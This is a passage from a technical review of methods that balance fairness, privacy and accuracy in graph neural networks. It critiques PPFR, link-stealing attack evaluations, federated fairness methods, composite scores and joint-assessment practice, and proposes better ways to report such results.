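θ stands for the model's weights, f for the bias score, L_v for the model's error on node v and ∇ for a gradient. H has the same meaning as in the unlearning update. The product −H⁻¹∇L_v estimates how the extra count would change the model's weights, and multiplying it by the gradient of f gives the estimated change in bias. A similar estimate, u_v, uses the total error on the labelled nodes instead of the bias score. The influence function is printed in the paper without the minus sign, but a second sign error in the optimisation cancels this out.

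The third step gives each labelled node a weight of 1 + w_v, where an ordinary node has a weight of 1. It chooses the values of w_v that

minimise Σ w_v b_v

subject to three limits, where n is the number of labelled nodes:

- Σ w_v² ≤ αn, which restricts the total amount of reweighting.
- Σ w_v u_v ≤ β Σ max(u_v, 0), which restricts the estimated rise in error.
- −1 ≤ w_v ≤ 1, so that no node counts less than zero times or more than twice.

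Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.9 and β to 0.1. Suppose there are only two labelled nodes, and that counting the first node once more would raise bias by 4 units, while counting the second once more would lower it by 2. If the limit on error has no effect, the optimisation gives the first node a weight of 0, which removes it, and the second a weight of 1.89. Without the limit on reweighting, which α sets, the second node's weight would be 2, so an α of 0.9 restricts the changes very little.

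The limit on error may be weak as well. The estimate u_v depends on the gradient of the total training error, which is zero once the model is fully trained. Every u_v would then be zero, and the limit would allow any set of weights. The limit has an effect only if training stops before that point. A developer could avoid the problem by measuring error on nodes that the model did not train on.

### Why PPFR protects privacy by changing the graph

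A developer could instead add the risk of link stealing to the same optimisation and choose weights that reduce both bias and leakage. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because of the correlations they found between bias and leakage. Where the correlation is negative, weights that reduce bias would tend to increase leakage, but four of the nine correlations are positive, so this reason does not apply to them. They report that optimising for both directly worked poorly, but give no figures.

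Their other reason is more convincing. Fairness training helps the attacker by pulling connected pairs together, but a developer can offset this by changing the graph to pull unconnected pairs together too. In principle, this does not reverse the gain in fairness.

PPFR therefore replaces the original connection matrix A with

A′ = A + ΔA,

where ΔA contains the added edges. For each node, the developer picks unconnected nodes at random from those with a different predicted label. The number of added neighbours is γ times the number of real ones.

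In the earlier two-class example, adding one edge between the classes reduced the distance between the two nodes it joined from 0.6 to 0.33. If every node gains one such edge, the distance between the classes falls by the same amount. This makes it harder for the attacker to rule out pairs from different classes, but also harder for the model to separate the classes.

### Results for PPFR

The table compares PPFR with ordinary training. For the three citation graphs, most of the accuracy figures again come from the composite score, which gives only the size of a change.

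| Model | Graph | Change in bias | Change in attack AUC | Size of accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora | −11.8% | −0.7% | 6% |
| GCN | Citeseer | −14.2% | −0.3% | 5% |
| GCN | Pubmed | −31.3% | −0.2% | 4% |
| GAT | Cora | −25.6% | −0.6% | 6% |
| GAT | Citeseer | −32.8% | +0.4% | 9% |
| GAT | Pubmed | −10.5% | −0.3% | 1% |
| GraphSAGE | Cora | −99.9% | −4.8% | 14% |
| GraphSAGE | Citeseer | −98.0% | −4.5% | 8% |
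| GraphSAGE | Pubmed | −41.6% | −4.8% | 7% |
| Not stated | Enzymes | −32.3% | −0.2% | 4% (fall) |
| Not stated | Credit | −91.9% | −9.4% | 3% (rise) |

With GCN and GAT, the changes in leakage are tiny. An AUC of 0.90 that falls by 0.7% becomes 0.894, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between runs. Used alone, the fairness penalty raised leakage by between 1.5% and 3.5% for these models. PPFR avoided most of that rise, but the attack remained about as successful as on an ordinary GNN.

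PPFR also lowered accuracy more than the penalty alone did. With a GCN on Cora, the penalty alone reduced bias about three times as much as PPFR did. If the penalty's effects shrink in proportion to its strength, a penalty a third as strong would reduce bias as much as PPFR, while raising the AUC by about 0.6% and lowering accuracy by about 0.3%. Compared with that weaker penalty, PPFR would lower the AUC by about 1.3% but also lower accuracy by more than 5%. These are only rough estimates, because Zhang and colleagues report no results for weaker penalties.

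One version of PPFR adds random edge noise instead of choosing edges between nodes with different labels. With a GCN on Cora, this version reduced bias by only 1.2% and raised the AUC by 0.3%, so choosing the edges helped. With GraphSAGE, the two versions had nearly the same effect on all three citation graphs. On Credit, both versions reduced bias and leakage and raised accuracy, although the original did slightly better on all three.

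PPFR usually lost much less accuracy than edge noise with a penalty, but not with GraphSAGE on Cora and Pubmed. On Cora, accuracy changed by 14% with PPFR and by 8% with edge noise and a penalty. On Pubmed, the figures were 7% and 4%.

An ablation, which varies the parts of a method separately, shows how the two parts of PPFR work against each other. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a GAT on Cora:

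- Longer fine-tuning with reweighting alone made the model fairer, but increased leakage and lowered accuracy.
- Adding more edges, with the length of fine-tuning fixed, reduced leakage but increased bias and lowered accuracy.
- Longer fine-tuning with a fixed number of added edges kept leakage at about the level of the ordinary model, but accuracy fell faster than with reweighting alone.

The developer therefore has to balance the number of added edges against the length of fine-tuning, and both reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reweighting may not be optimal because few nodes are labelled. They also say that their leakage analysis, which guided the choice of edges, covered only pairs of nodes in the same class.

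### Why the added edges give no guarantee

PPFR's added edges do not provide differential privacy. The method never removes a real edge, and it adds edges only between nodes with different predicted labels. Anyone with the modified graph and the predicted labels would know that every edge between nodes with the same label was real. On Cora, where 81% of citations join papers of the same class, that would probably expose most citations.

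An attacker would normally see only the model's predictions, but these have no privacy guarantee because the model first trained on the true graph. The version with random edge noise has no guarantee either, because its noise protects the graph used in fine-tuning but not what the model learned earlier.

*LinkTeller* proves that if a model has edge differential privacy and an attacker initially knows only the graph's density, the share of node pairs flagged by the attacker that are real edges is at most e^ε times the density. On Cora, one node pair in 675 is an edge, so at ε = 3 no more than 3% of the flagged pairs would be real edges on average. PPFR has no such guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only against the simplest link-stealing attack.

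*LinkTeller* also describes a stronger attack, in which the attacker slightly changes one node's features and checks which other nodes' predictions change. In a two-layer GCN, the change can affect only nodes within two steps, and it usually affects direct neighbours most. PPFR leaves all real edges in place, so this attack would probably still find many of them.

### Individual fairness with private features

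Methods for other notions of fairness and privacy include NT-FairGNN, which combines group fairness with randomised sensitive attributes, and FairDefense, which makes the exposure of links more equal. *Individual fairness for local private graph neural network* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) combines individual fairness with local privacy in a method called LPF-IFGNN. According to Zhang and colleagues, LPF-IFGNN protects nodes' features and labels, but Wang, Gu and colleagues do not examine how fairness and privacy affect each other.

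Protecting features and labels does not hide edges. If LPF-IFGNN makes predictions for connected people more similar, it could also make their connections easier for an attacker to infer, even while their features stay protected.

Local noise can also make individual fairness harder to achieve, because two people with identical data will report different values. Suppose each person adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a feature, and the model averages the reports in each neighbourhood. If two neighbourhoods have the same true average but no members in common, the noise will make their reported averages differ. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.71 if each neighbourhood has four people, and 0.28 if each has 25. People with few connections are therefore more likely to receive predictions that differ from those of similar people.

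*Fair and Privacy-Preserving Graph Neural Network* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a DASFAA conference paper by members of the same group, outlines a broader PhD project to make GNNs fair, private and accurate. Its abstract does not define fairness or privacy or report any results, so it is not evidence that a method can achieve all three.

### Federated learning and fairness between groups

In federated learning, data holders called clients train a shared model without sharing their raw data. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the updated model to a central server, which combines the updates. These updates can still reveal the raw data. In a film recommendation system, for example, an unprotected update can show which films a user has rated, because only those films affect the update.

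Agrawal, Sirohi and colleagues, in *No Prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* (2024), treat each user as a client. Their method, F2PGNN, predicts users' ratings and aims to make its average error equal between groups, such as men and women or active and less active users. It is also meant to hide users' ratings and group membership from the server.

To make the model fairer, F2PGNN changes how strongly it learns from each user. The server publishes the average performance for each of the two groups. Users in the better-served group multiply their gradient by 1 − β, and users in the other group multiply theirs by 1 + β. At β = 0.5, each user in the worse-served group has three times the influence of a user in the better-served group. The server calculates the averages from noisy reports so that no user has to state their group openly.

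Agrawal and colleagues report that F2PGNN is 47% to 99% fairer than an earlier federated system. Most of that difference remains with the fairness adjustment turned off (β = 0). On Amazon film ratings, the gap in error between active and less active users was 2.54 with the earlier system and 0.016 with F2PGNN at β = 0. Raising β to 0.9 reduced the gap to 0.005. Across the five comparisons, this increase in β reduced the gap by 1% to 67% and changed the overall error by less than 3%.

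Users also clip their gradients and add Laplace noise before updating the model. An appendix to the 2023 version of *No prejudice!* reports that fairness still generally improved as β increased, although the results became more erratic and the pattern did not hold at low values of β on the Amazon data. In that test, the paper's formula gives a privacy budget of up to 5.3 per update. Budgets add up across updates, so a user who took part in 20 rounds could use more than 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

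The formula also understates the budget for each update because it requires a limit on the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, but the method limits the square root of the sum of squares. For a gradient with 64 numbers, the sum can be eight times that square root, so the true budget could be eight times what the formula gives.

Agrawal and colleagues did not run an attack to measure leakage. They plotted the noisy reports of one user from each of three datasets to show that the server cannot identify a user's group. If users draw new noise in every round, the server could average a user's reports over many rounds to cancel out most of the noise.

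*FedFairGNN* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) also aims for fairness between demographic groups, but in fraud detection by several institutions. The method reweights edges, separates the gradients for fairness from those for accuracy, and adds differential privacy. Dang and Nguyen report much smaller demographic disparities on three datasets, each divided among three clients. They mention no test of leakage in their abstract.

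### Federated learning and fairness between data holders

In other federated methods, "fairness" means something else. *Toward Fair Federated Graph Learning* (Wu, Pang and colleagues) focuses on nodes that a model predicts badly, for example because they belong to a rare class. In *FairGFL* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), fairness means that the model works equally well for each client.

Zhou and colleagues study clients whose graphs overlap, such as banks with some of the same customers. They find that the shared model tends to work better for clients with more overlap, partly because the shared customers count several times in training. Their method, FairGFL, estimates the overlaps and multiplies each client's model by 1/(1 + O) when combining them, where O is the sum of that client's overlaps with the others. If a bank shares half its customers with each of two other banks, O is 1 and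 its model counts half as much as that of a bank with no overlap. FairGFL also penalizes the highest error among clients, which keeps the model from becoming too inaccurate for any of them.

The server needs a sample of each client's graph to estimate the overlaps. Clients add noise to the features and edges in the sample, with a privacy budget of 3 for each number in a node's features and 1 for each possible edge. A customer described by ten numbers could therefore use a total budget of 30 in one upload. The clients send their model updates without noise. Zhou and colleagues say they could protect the updates too, but that privacy was not their main focus.

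On Cora and Citeseer, weaker privacy made FairGFL fairer, because the server could estimate the overlaps more accurately. This trade-off arises because the method needs private information to correct unfairness, much as a developer needs people's sensitive attributes to measure a parity gap. Zhou and colleagues measured how the noise affected accuracy and fairness, but did not test whether an attacker could recover customers or edges from the uploads.

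A model can perform equally well for every client and still treat social groups unequally. Suppose two banks each have equal numbers of male and female customers, and a shared model is right about 95% of the men and 85% of the women at both. The model is 90% accurate for each bank, so it is perfectly fair by FairGFL's standard, but at both banks it makes three times as many errors about women as about men.

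## Assessing fairness, privacy and accuracy together

A model can do well on a test of one property because it has become worse in a way the test does not measure. The model shared by the two banks looks fair if the banks compare only their overall accuracy. Testing fairness and privacy on different models, or trying only one attack, can also mislead assessors.

### Fair models that approve almost everyone

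*FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares nine GNNs on the Credit graph, seven of them earlier methods for group fairness. Besides the usual measures, it reports the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label whom the model predicts to be positive. The table shows five of the nine, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | False positive rate |
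|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 14.6 | 12.3 | 75.7% | 46.0% |
| FairSIN | 0.5 | 0.4 | 77.9% | 99.8% |
| FairGP | 0.7 | 0.9 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| DAB-GNN | 1.6 | 1.3 | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| FairGSE | 5.1 | 3.4 | 75.1% | 41.5% |

FairSIN has the smallest gaps and the second-highest accuracy of all nine models. But 78% of the clients have a positive label, so a lender that approved everyone would be right 78% of the time and have gaps of zero. FairSIN comes very close to doing this. The test set was a quarter of the 30,000 clients, of whom about 1,650 would have had a negative label, and FairSIN refused about four of those. (The paper describes the positives as defaulters in one place, but the 78% share and its later discussion suggest that they are the clients who repay.)

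Balanced accuracy, here the average of the success rates for positive and negative clients, shows the problem. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 68% for the ordinary GCN, 50% for FairSIN and 69% for FairGSE. A privacy test might miss it, because a decision that is the same for nearly everyone reveals almost nothing about a person's group or connections.

Ye and colleagues' method, FairGSE, reweights the graph's edges to maximise structural entropy, which is higher when the weight is spread evenly among the people in each group and when more of it connects people from different groups. A second training term keeps the new graph close to the original.

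FairGSE had the lowest false positive rate on Credit, though not the smallest fairness gaps. The 39% reduction in false positive rate reported in the paper's abstract comes from a comparison with one method, FairVGNN, on Pokec-n. Two other fair methods had rates of about 19% on that dataset, compared with 18.5% for FairGSE. The paper also states a theorem that limits the false positive rate of any classifier trained on a graph with high structural entropy. The theorem can't hold in general, because a classifier that approves everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on any graph.

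### Results from different models and different attacks

On Cora, a fairness penalty reduced a GCN's bias by 35.5% and left its accuracy at 85.4%. Edge noise with a penalty reduced the link-stealing attack's AUC by 18.2%. No single model achieved all three results, although a developer could truthfully report each one. The model with only the penalty leaked slightly more than an ordinary one, and the model with edge noise classified only about 49% of papers correctly. Combining results from different papers can mislead readers in the same way. For example, GraphGini's fairness results and EdgeRefine's privacy results don't show that one model can achieve both, because GraphGini has no test of leakage and EdgeRefine has no test of fairness.

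The choice of attack can matter just as much. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who try to reconstruct all the connections in part of a graph. They could then identify isolated communities or the people who hold a network together, which they could not do from a few stolen edges.

The attacker can query the model and knows the nodes' features and how many edges the target area has. The attacker scores every pair of nodes and guesses that the highest-scoring pairs are connected, up to the known number of edges. One version of the attack scores pairs by how similar the model's predictions for the two nodes are. Another scores them by how much a change around one node affects the prediction for the other.

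Fu and colleagues measure leakage as the Jaccard similarity J between the true edges and the guessed ones. Since there are as many guesses as true edges, an attacker who finds a share x of the edges has

J = x / (2 − x), so x = 2J / (1 + J).

The table shows their results for a GCN on Cora, converted with this formula. All three defences provide edge differential privacy with a budget of ε = 7.

| Defence | Edges found by similarity | Edges found by influence | Model's accuracy |
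|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 100% | 83.4% |
| EdgeRand (randomises every pair) | 41% | 98% | 74.0% |
| LPGNet (adds noise to counts of neighbours) | 40% | 29% | 70.1% |
| GAP (adds noise to neighbourhood averages) | 9% | 3% | 59.5% |

The influence attack finds nearly all the edges with EdgeRand but fewer than a third with LPGNet. An assessor who ran only the similarity attack would conclude that the two methods protect edges about equally well. However, the similarity attack finds more edges than the influence attack with LPGNet and GAP.

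EdgeRand's weak privacy budget explains much of its failure. Each target area had 100 nodes, which form 4,950 pairs. At ε = 7, each pair has a 0.09% chance of switching between connected and unconnected, so the noise changes only four or five pairs in the area. This leaves the true connections almost intact and adds few false ones to confuse the attacker. Across all of Cora, the same noise adds about 3,300 false edges to roughly 5,300 real ones, which probably explains the model's lower accuracy.

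These results probably overstate how much an attacker could learn about a whole graph. Among 100 nodes chosen from the same neighbourhood, a much larger share of pairs are connected than in Cora as a whole, and a real attacker might not know the exact number of edges.

Fu and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the model on an artificial graph with none of the real edges. They report that accuracy falls by at most 0.1%, but they do not evaluate fairness. The artificial graph gives every person a new set of neighbours, so its effect on different groups needs testing too.

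### The trouble with a single score

Zhang and colleagues combine the three properties into one score:

score = (change in bias × change in attack AUC) / |change in accuracy|.

Each change is a fraction of the ordinary model's value. If bias and leakage both fall, the two negative changes multiply to give a positive score. A higher score should mean a larger benefit for each unit of accuracy lost.

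For a GCN on Cora, the scores of the two methods that aim at both goals are:

- Edge noise with a penalty: (−0.745 × −0.182) / 0.43 = 0.317.
- PPFR, which reweights training nodes and adds edges: (−0.118 × −0.007) / 0.06 = 0.015.

Edge noise with a penalty scores about 21 times as high as PPFR, although it loses 43% of the model's accuracy, compared with 6% for PPFR. The paper shows these losses only in a chart, so the percentages are calculated from the scores. Across three citation graphs and three types of GNN, edge noise with a penalty scores higher than PPFR in six of the nine cases.

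The score multiplies the gains in fairness and privacy, then divides by the loss of accuracy. If a stronger version of a method doubles both gains and the loss, its score doubles. The score therefore favours drastic interventions even when they gain no more fairness or privacy for each unit of accuracy lost.

The sign of the score can also be misleading. If a method raises bias by 20%, raises the attack's AUC by 10% and lowers accuracy by 5%, its score is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 0.4. This is better than either score above, even though the method made bias, privacy and accuracy all worse. Zhang and colleagues note that bias and leakage never both rose in their experiments, but other users of the score could not assume the same.

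Dividing by the change in accuracy also inflates the score when that change is small. A method that lowers bias by 1%, AUC by 1% and accuracy by 0.01% scores 1.0, while one that lowers bias by 30%, AUC by 10% and accuracy by 4% scores only 0.75. If accuracy does not change, the score is undefined.

This makes the score very sensitive to chance. On Pubmed with a GAT, the version of PPFR with random edge noise scored −2.06, which implies accuracy changed by about 0.4%. With the same bias and leakage but an accuracy change of 0.1%, the score would have been −7.9.

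Because the formula uses only the size of the change in accuracy, it also penalises improvements. On Credit, PPFR raised accuracy by 3.3% and scored 2.65, but a gain twice as large would have halved its score.

Relative changes in AUC are also hard to interpret, because an AUC of 0.5 already means guessing. Falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and from 0.95 to 0.86 are both about 9%, but the first leaves the attack no better than guessing, while the second leaves most of the risk in place.

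Zhang and colleagues say accuracy matters most, and they look for methods with a positive score and a small loss of accuracy rather than choosing by the score alone. But a reader who needs to see the accuracy anyway gains little from the score.

### Thresholds and the Pareto frontier

One alternative is to set minimum standards for fairness, privacy and accuracy before testing. Another is to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats. One model beats another if it is at least as good on all three properties and better on at least one.

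Suppose a lender has trained four models:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 12 points | 0.90 |
| B | 84% | 4 points | 0.92 |
| C | 81% | 5 points | 0.74 |
| D | 80% | 7 points | 0.78 |

Model C beats D on all three properties, so the lender can discard D whatever its priorities are. The other three are on the frontier, since A is the most accurate, B has the smallest gap and C leaks the least. The lender can't choose among them from the frontier alone.

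If the lender had required at least 80% accuracy, a gap of at most 6 points and an AUC of at most 0.75, only C would pass. If it had required at least 82% accuracy instead, no model would pass. The lender could then train more models, relax a standard or decide not to use a GNN for this purpose. Setting the standards in advance lets anyone reviewing the decision see whether the lender relaxed one to accept a model it preferred.

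Thresholds don't show how far a model is from the limit. A model with an AUC of 0.76 fails just as one with 0.99 does, and a model that passes easily is rated the same as one that barely passes. It therefore makes sense to use thresholds to rule out unacceptable models and the frontier to compare those that remain.

The Pareto frontier becomes less useful as the number of properties grows, because almost no model is then worse than another on every property. If a lender compares ten models whose rankings on different properties are unrelated, an average of about three will be on the frontier with two properties, five with three and eight with five. An assessor who tests many groups and attacks should decide beforehand which few results will determine the choice of model.

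Chance variation affects both methods. If model C's parity gap varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, nearly a third of runs will exceed the 6-point limit. The lender should therefore test the exact model it will use, as well as the method that produced it.

### What a joint assessment should report

The problems above, and those in earlier sections, suggest what a reader needs to know:

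- The notions of fairness and privacy, and the groups. A model can have no parity gap and a large equal opportunity gap, and a fair result for region may not apply to gender. If people randomised their sensitive attributes, the report should give the corrected gap.
- One clearly described attacker, including the data the attacker has, which outputs are visible and whether the attacker can alter a node's features. Assessors should try every strong attack available to that attacker and report the most successful. For differential privacy, they should also state ε, δ and the protected unit.
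- Every property before and after each intervention, on the same model. Otherwise the results may describe a combination of strengths that no model has. Accuracy should include the false positive and false negative rates.
- Several strengths of each intervention. A weaker fairness penalty might have been a better choice than PPFR, for example.
- Several random seeds, with the variation between them. A seed sets the random choices in training, and one lucky run can make a method look better than it is.
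- Accuracy and attack success for each subgroup. Suleymanov and colleagues' audit shows why, since the smaller subgroups were consistently more exposed.
- The graph's density, and its homophily in both the label and the sensitive attribute. The argument that individual fairness exposes edges depends on a sparse, homophilous graph.
- A repeat of the tests after an update or a large number of deletions. Either can change a model's fairness, and an attacker who recorded the old outputs can compare them with the new ones.

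Five seeds are often too few to compare the parity gaps of two methods. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the ordinary GCN's parity gap on Credit had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across runs. If both methods vary this much and an assessor trains each five times, the difference between their average gaps has a standard error of 2.7 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 37 runs of each method.

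Credit also shows why homophily should be reported for both the label and the sensitive attribute. In the version that Ye and colleagues used, the average client has 95.8 connections, of which only 3.8 are to someone in the other age group, so about 96% of edges join people in the same age group. Zhang and colleagues report a homophily of only 0.62 for the label, which is repayment. A client's connections are therefore more useful for inferring their age group than for predicting whether they will repay.

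### Predicting side effects before testing

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, propose a way to predict how a defence against one risk will affect another. They suggest that most side effects come from overfitting and from memorising individual records, and list factors that influence both, such as the amount of training data, the model's size and how much its outputs differ between groups.

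To predict how a defence will affect a risk, a developer looks for factors that the defence changes and that the risk varies with. If the defence tends to move a factor in the direction in which the risk grows, it should make the risk worse; otherwise, it should reduce the risk. Where factors give conflicting predictions, the developer uses expert judgement to decide which matters most, and then tests the prediction.

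The table applies this procedure to three pairs of goals from earlier sections.

| Defence | Risk | Shared factor | Prediction | Evidence in earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group fairness | Attribute inference | Differences in outputs between groups | Lower risk | Agrees, for statistical parity and an attacker who sees only decisions |
| Group fairness | Membership inference | Distance from training records to the decision boundary | Higher risk | Mixed |
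| Differential privacy | Unfairness between groups | Number of rare classes with few records | Lower risk | Usually the opposite |

The decision boundary is where the model's answer changes from one class to another. Group fairness tends to move it closer to some training records, which makes them easier to identify. Another shared factor suggests a lower risk of membership inference, but in the framework, distance to the boundary matters more.

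The third prediction fails because the framework records correlations instead of causes. Differential privacy works less well on data with many rare classes, and unfairness tends to be worse on such data, so the rule predicts that differential privacy reduces unfairness. But differential privacy doesn't change how rare the classes are, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's own survey finds that it usually widens the accuracy gap between groups. They acknowledge a few exceptions to the procedure and report that experiments confirmed two new predictions.

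The framework also has no factor for connections between people, because it was not designed for graphs. A developer could add one, such as how much closer the predictions are for connected pairs than for unconnected pairs. Individual fairness tends to increase that difference, and link stealing attacks exploit it, so the rule would predict the conflict that Zhang and colleagues described. But it would have been wrong in the cases where leakage fell.

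Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, address a related question: whether two defences still work when a developer uses both. A common rule of thumb is that they do if they apply at different stages, meaning before, during or after training. The paper's method, Def\Con, refines this rule:

1. If both defences apply at the same stage, they conflict when the second one changes the whole model or dataset, because it may undo the first.
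2. If they apply at different stages, they conflict only when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. For example, some watermarks, which help to prove who owns a model, rely on the model memorising unusual records. Differential privacy limits that memorising.

On eight combinations from earlier research, Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 40% for the rule of thumb. On 30 combinations that nobody had studied before, the figures were 86% and 36%. The second result is stronger evidence because the researchers used earlier studies to develop the method. Their own experiments used two image datasets and no graphs.

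Def\Con does not consider the model's accuracy or cover individual fairness, and combining edge noise with a fairness penalty shows why both matter. Under Def\Con's rules, the two would not conflict, because the noise is applied before training and the penalty during it, and the noise does not rely on a weakness that the penalty removes. Yet this combination usually reduced accuracy sharply and sometimes raised bias. Rules like these can help a developer decide what to test first, but a combination still needs testing when they predict no conflict.

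### What the NIST framework says about trade-offs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which reproduces a section of the framework, warns that treating each property of a system separately will not make the system trustworthy, because there are usually trade-offs. For example, when data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can then affect decisions about fairness.

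The framework says people should use their judgement to choose the measures and exact thresholds. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST notes that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". That choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. According to a summary by Inside Tech Media, measurement gives managers a traceable basis for these decisions.

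Following some of NIST's advice would have revealed the problem with FairSIN. NIST recommends that accuracy measures account for false positive and false negative rates, and says they may include separate results for different segments of the data.

The section sets no numerical limits and describes no procedure for testing several properties together. Two lenders could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about models A, B and C, provided each could justify its choice. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

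### The cost of testing everything together

One objection to joint testing is that it takes too many resources. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan point out that experiments become resource-intensive when a developer wants to combine several defences. The eight types of defence they consider can be combined in 247 ways, including 28 pairs.

Even a simple study needs many training runs. Suppose a developer tests a fairness penalty at three strengths and edge noise at three strengths, both separately and in all nine combinations. Adding an ordinary model for comparison makes 16 settings, and training each with ten random seeds would take 160 runs.

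For small graphs, this is not a serious obstacle. In the deletion experiments by Liu and colleagues, retraining a GCN on a graph of criminal defendants took 22 seconds, so 160 runs would take about an hour. The same number of runs could take much longer for a company with a graph of millions of customers.

The developer can reduce the number of runs by testing in two stages. The first stage would run each of the 16 settings with three seeds, taking 48 runs, to show which settings are clearly unacceptable. The second would run the four best settings with ten new seeds each, bringing the total to 88 runs. The new seeds matter because some of the four may have done well in the first stage by luck.

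Testing an existing model for more properties often takes little computation. The assessor can calculate accuracy, both group gaps and the bias score from one set of predictions, and the simplest link-stealing attack uses the same predictions. Attacks such as LiRA take much more computation because they require many imitation models, so the developer could run them only on the final candidates.

Repeated training can also weaken privacy. If each private run has a budget of ε = 1 and the developer publishes results from all 160, the total budget could reach 160. With edge noise, the developer can add the noise once and train every model on the same noisy graph. Further training then does not weaken the guarantee, as long as nothing else uses the true edges. If the developer publishes results for three noise levels, such as ε = 1, 3 and 5, the total budget is 9, however many models the developer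 trains on each graph.
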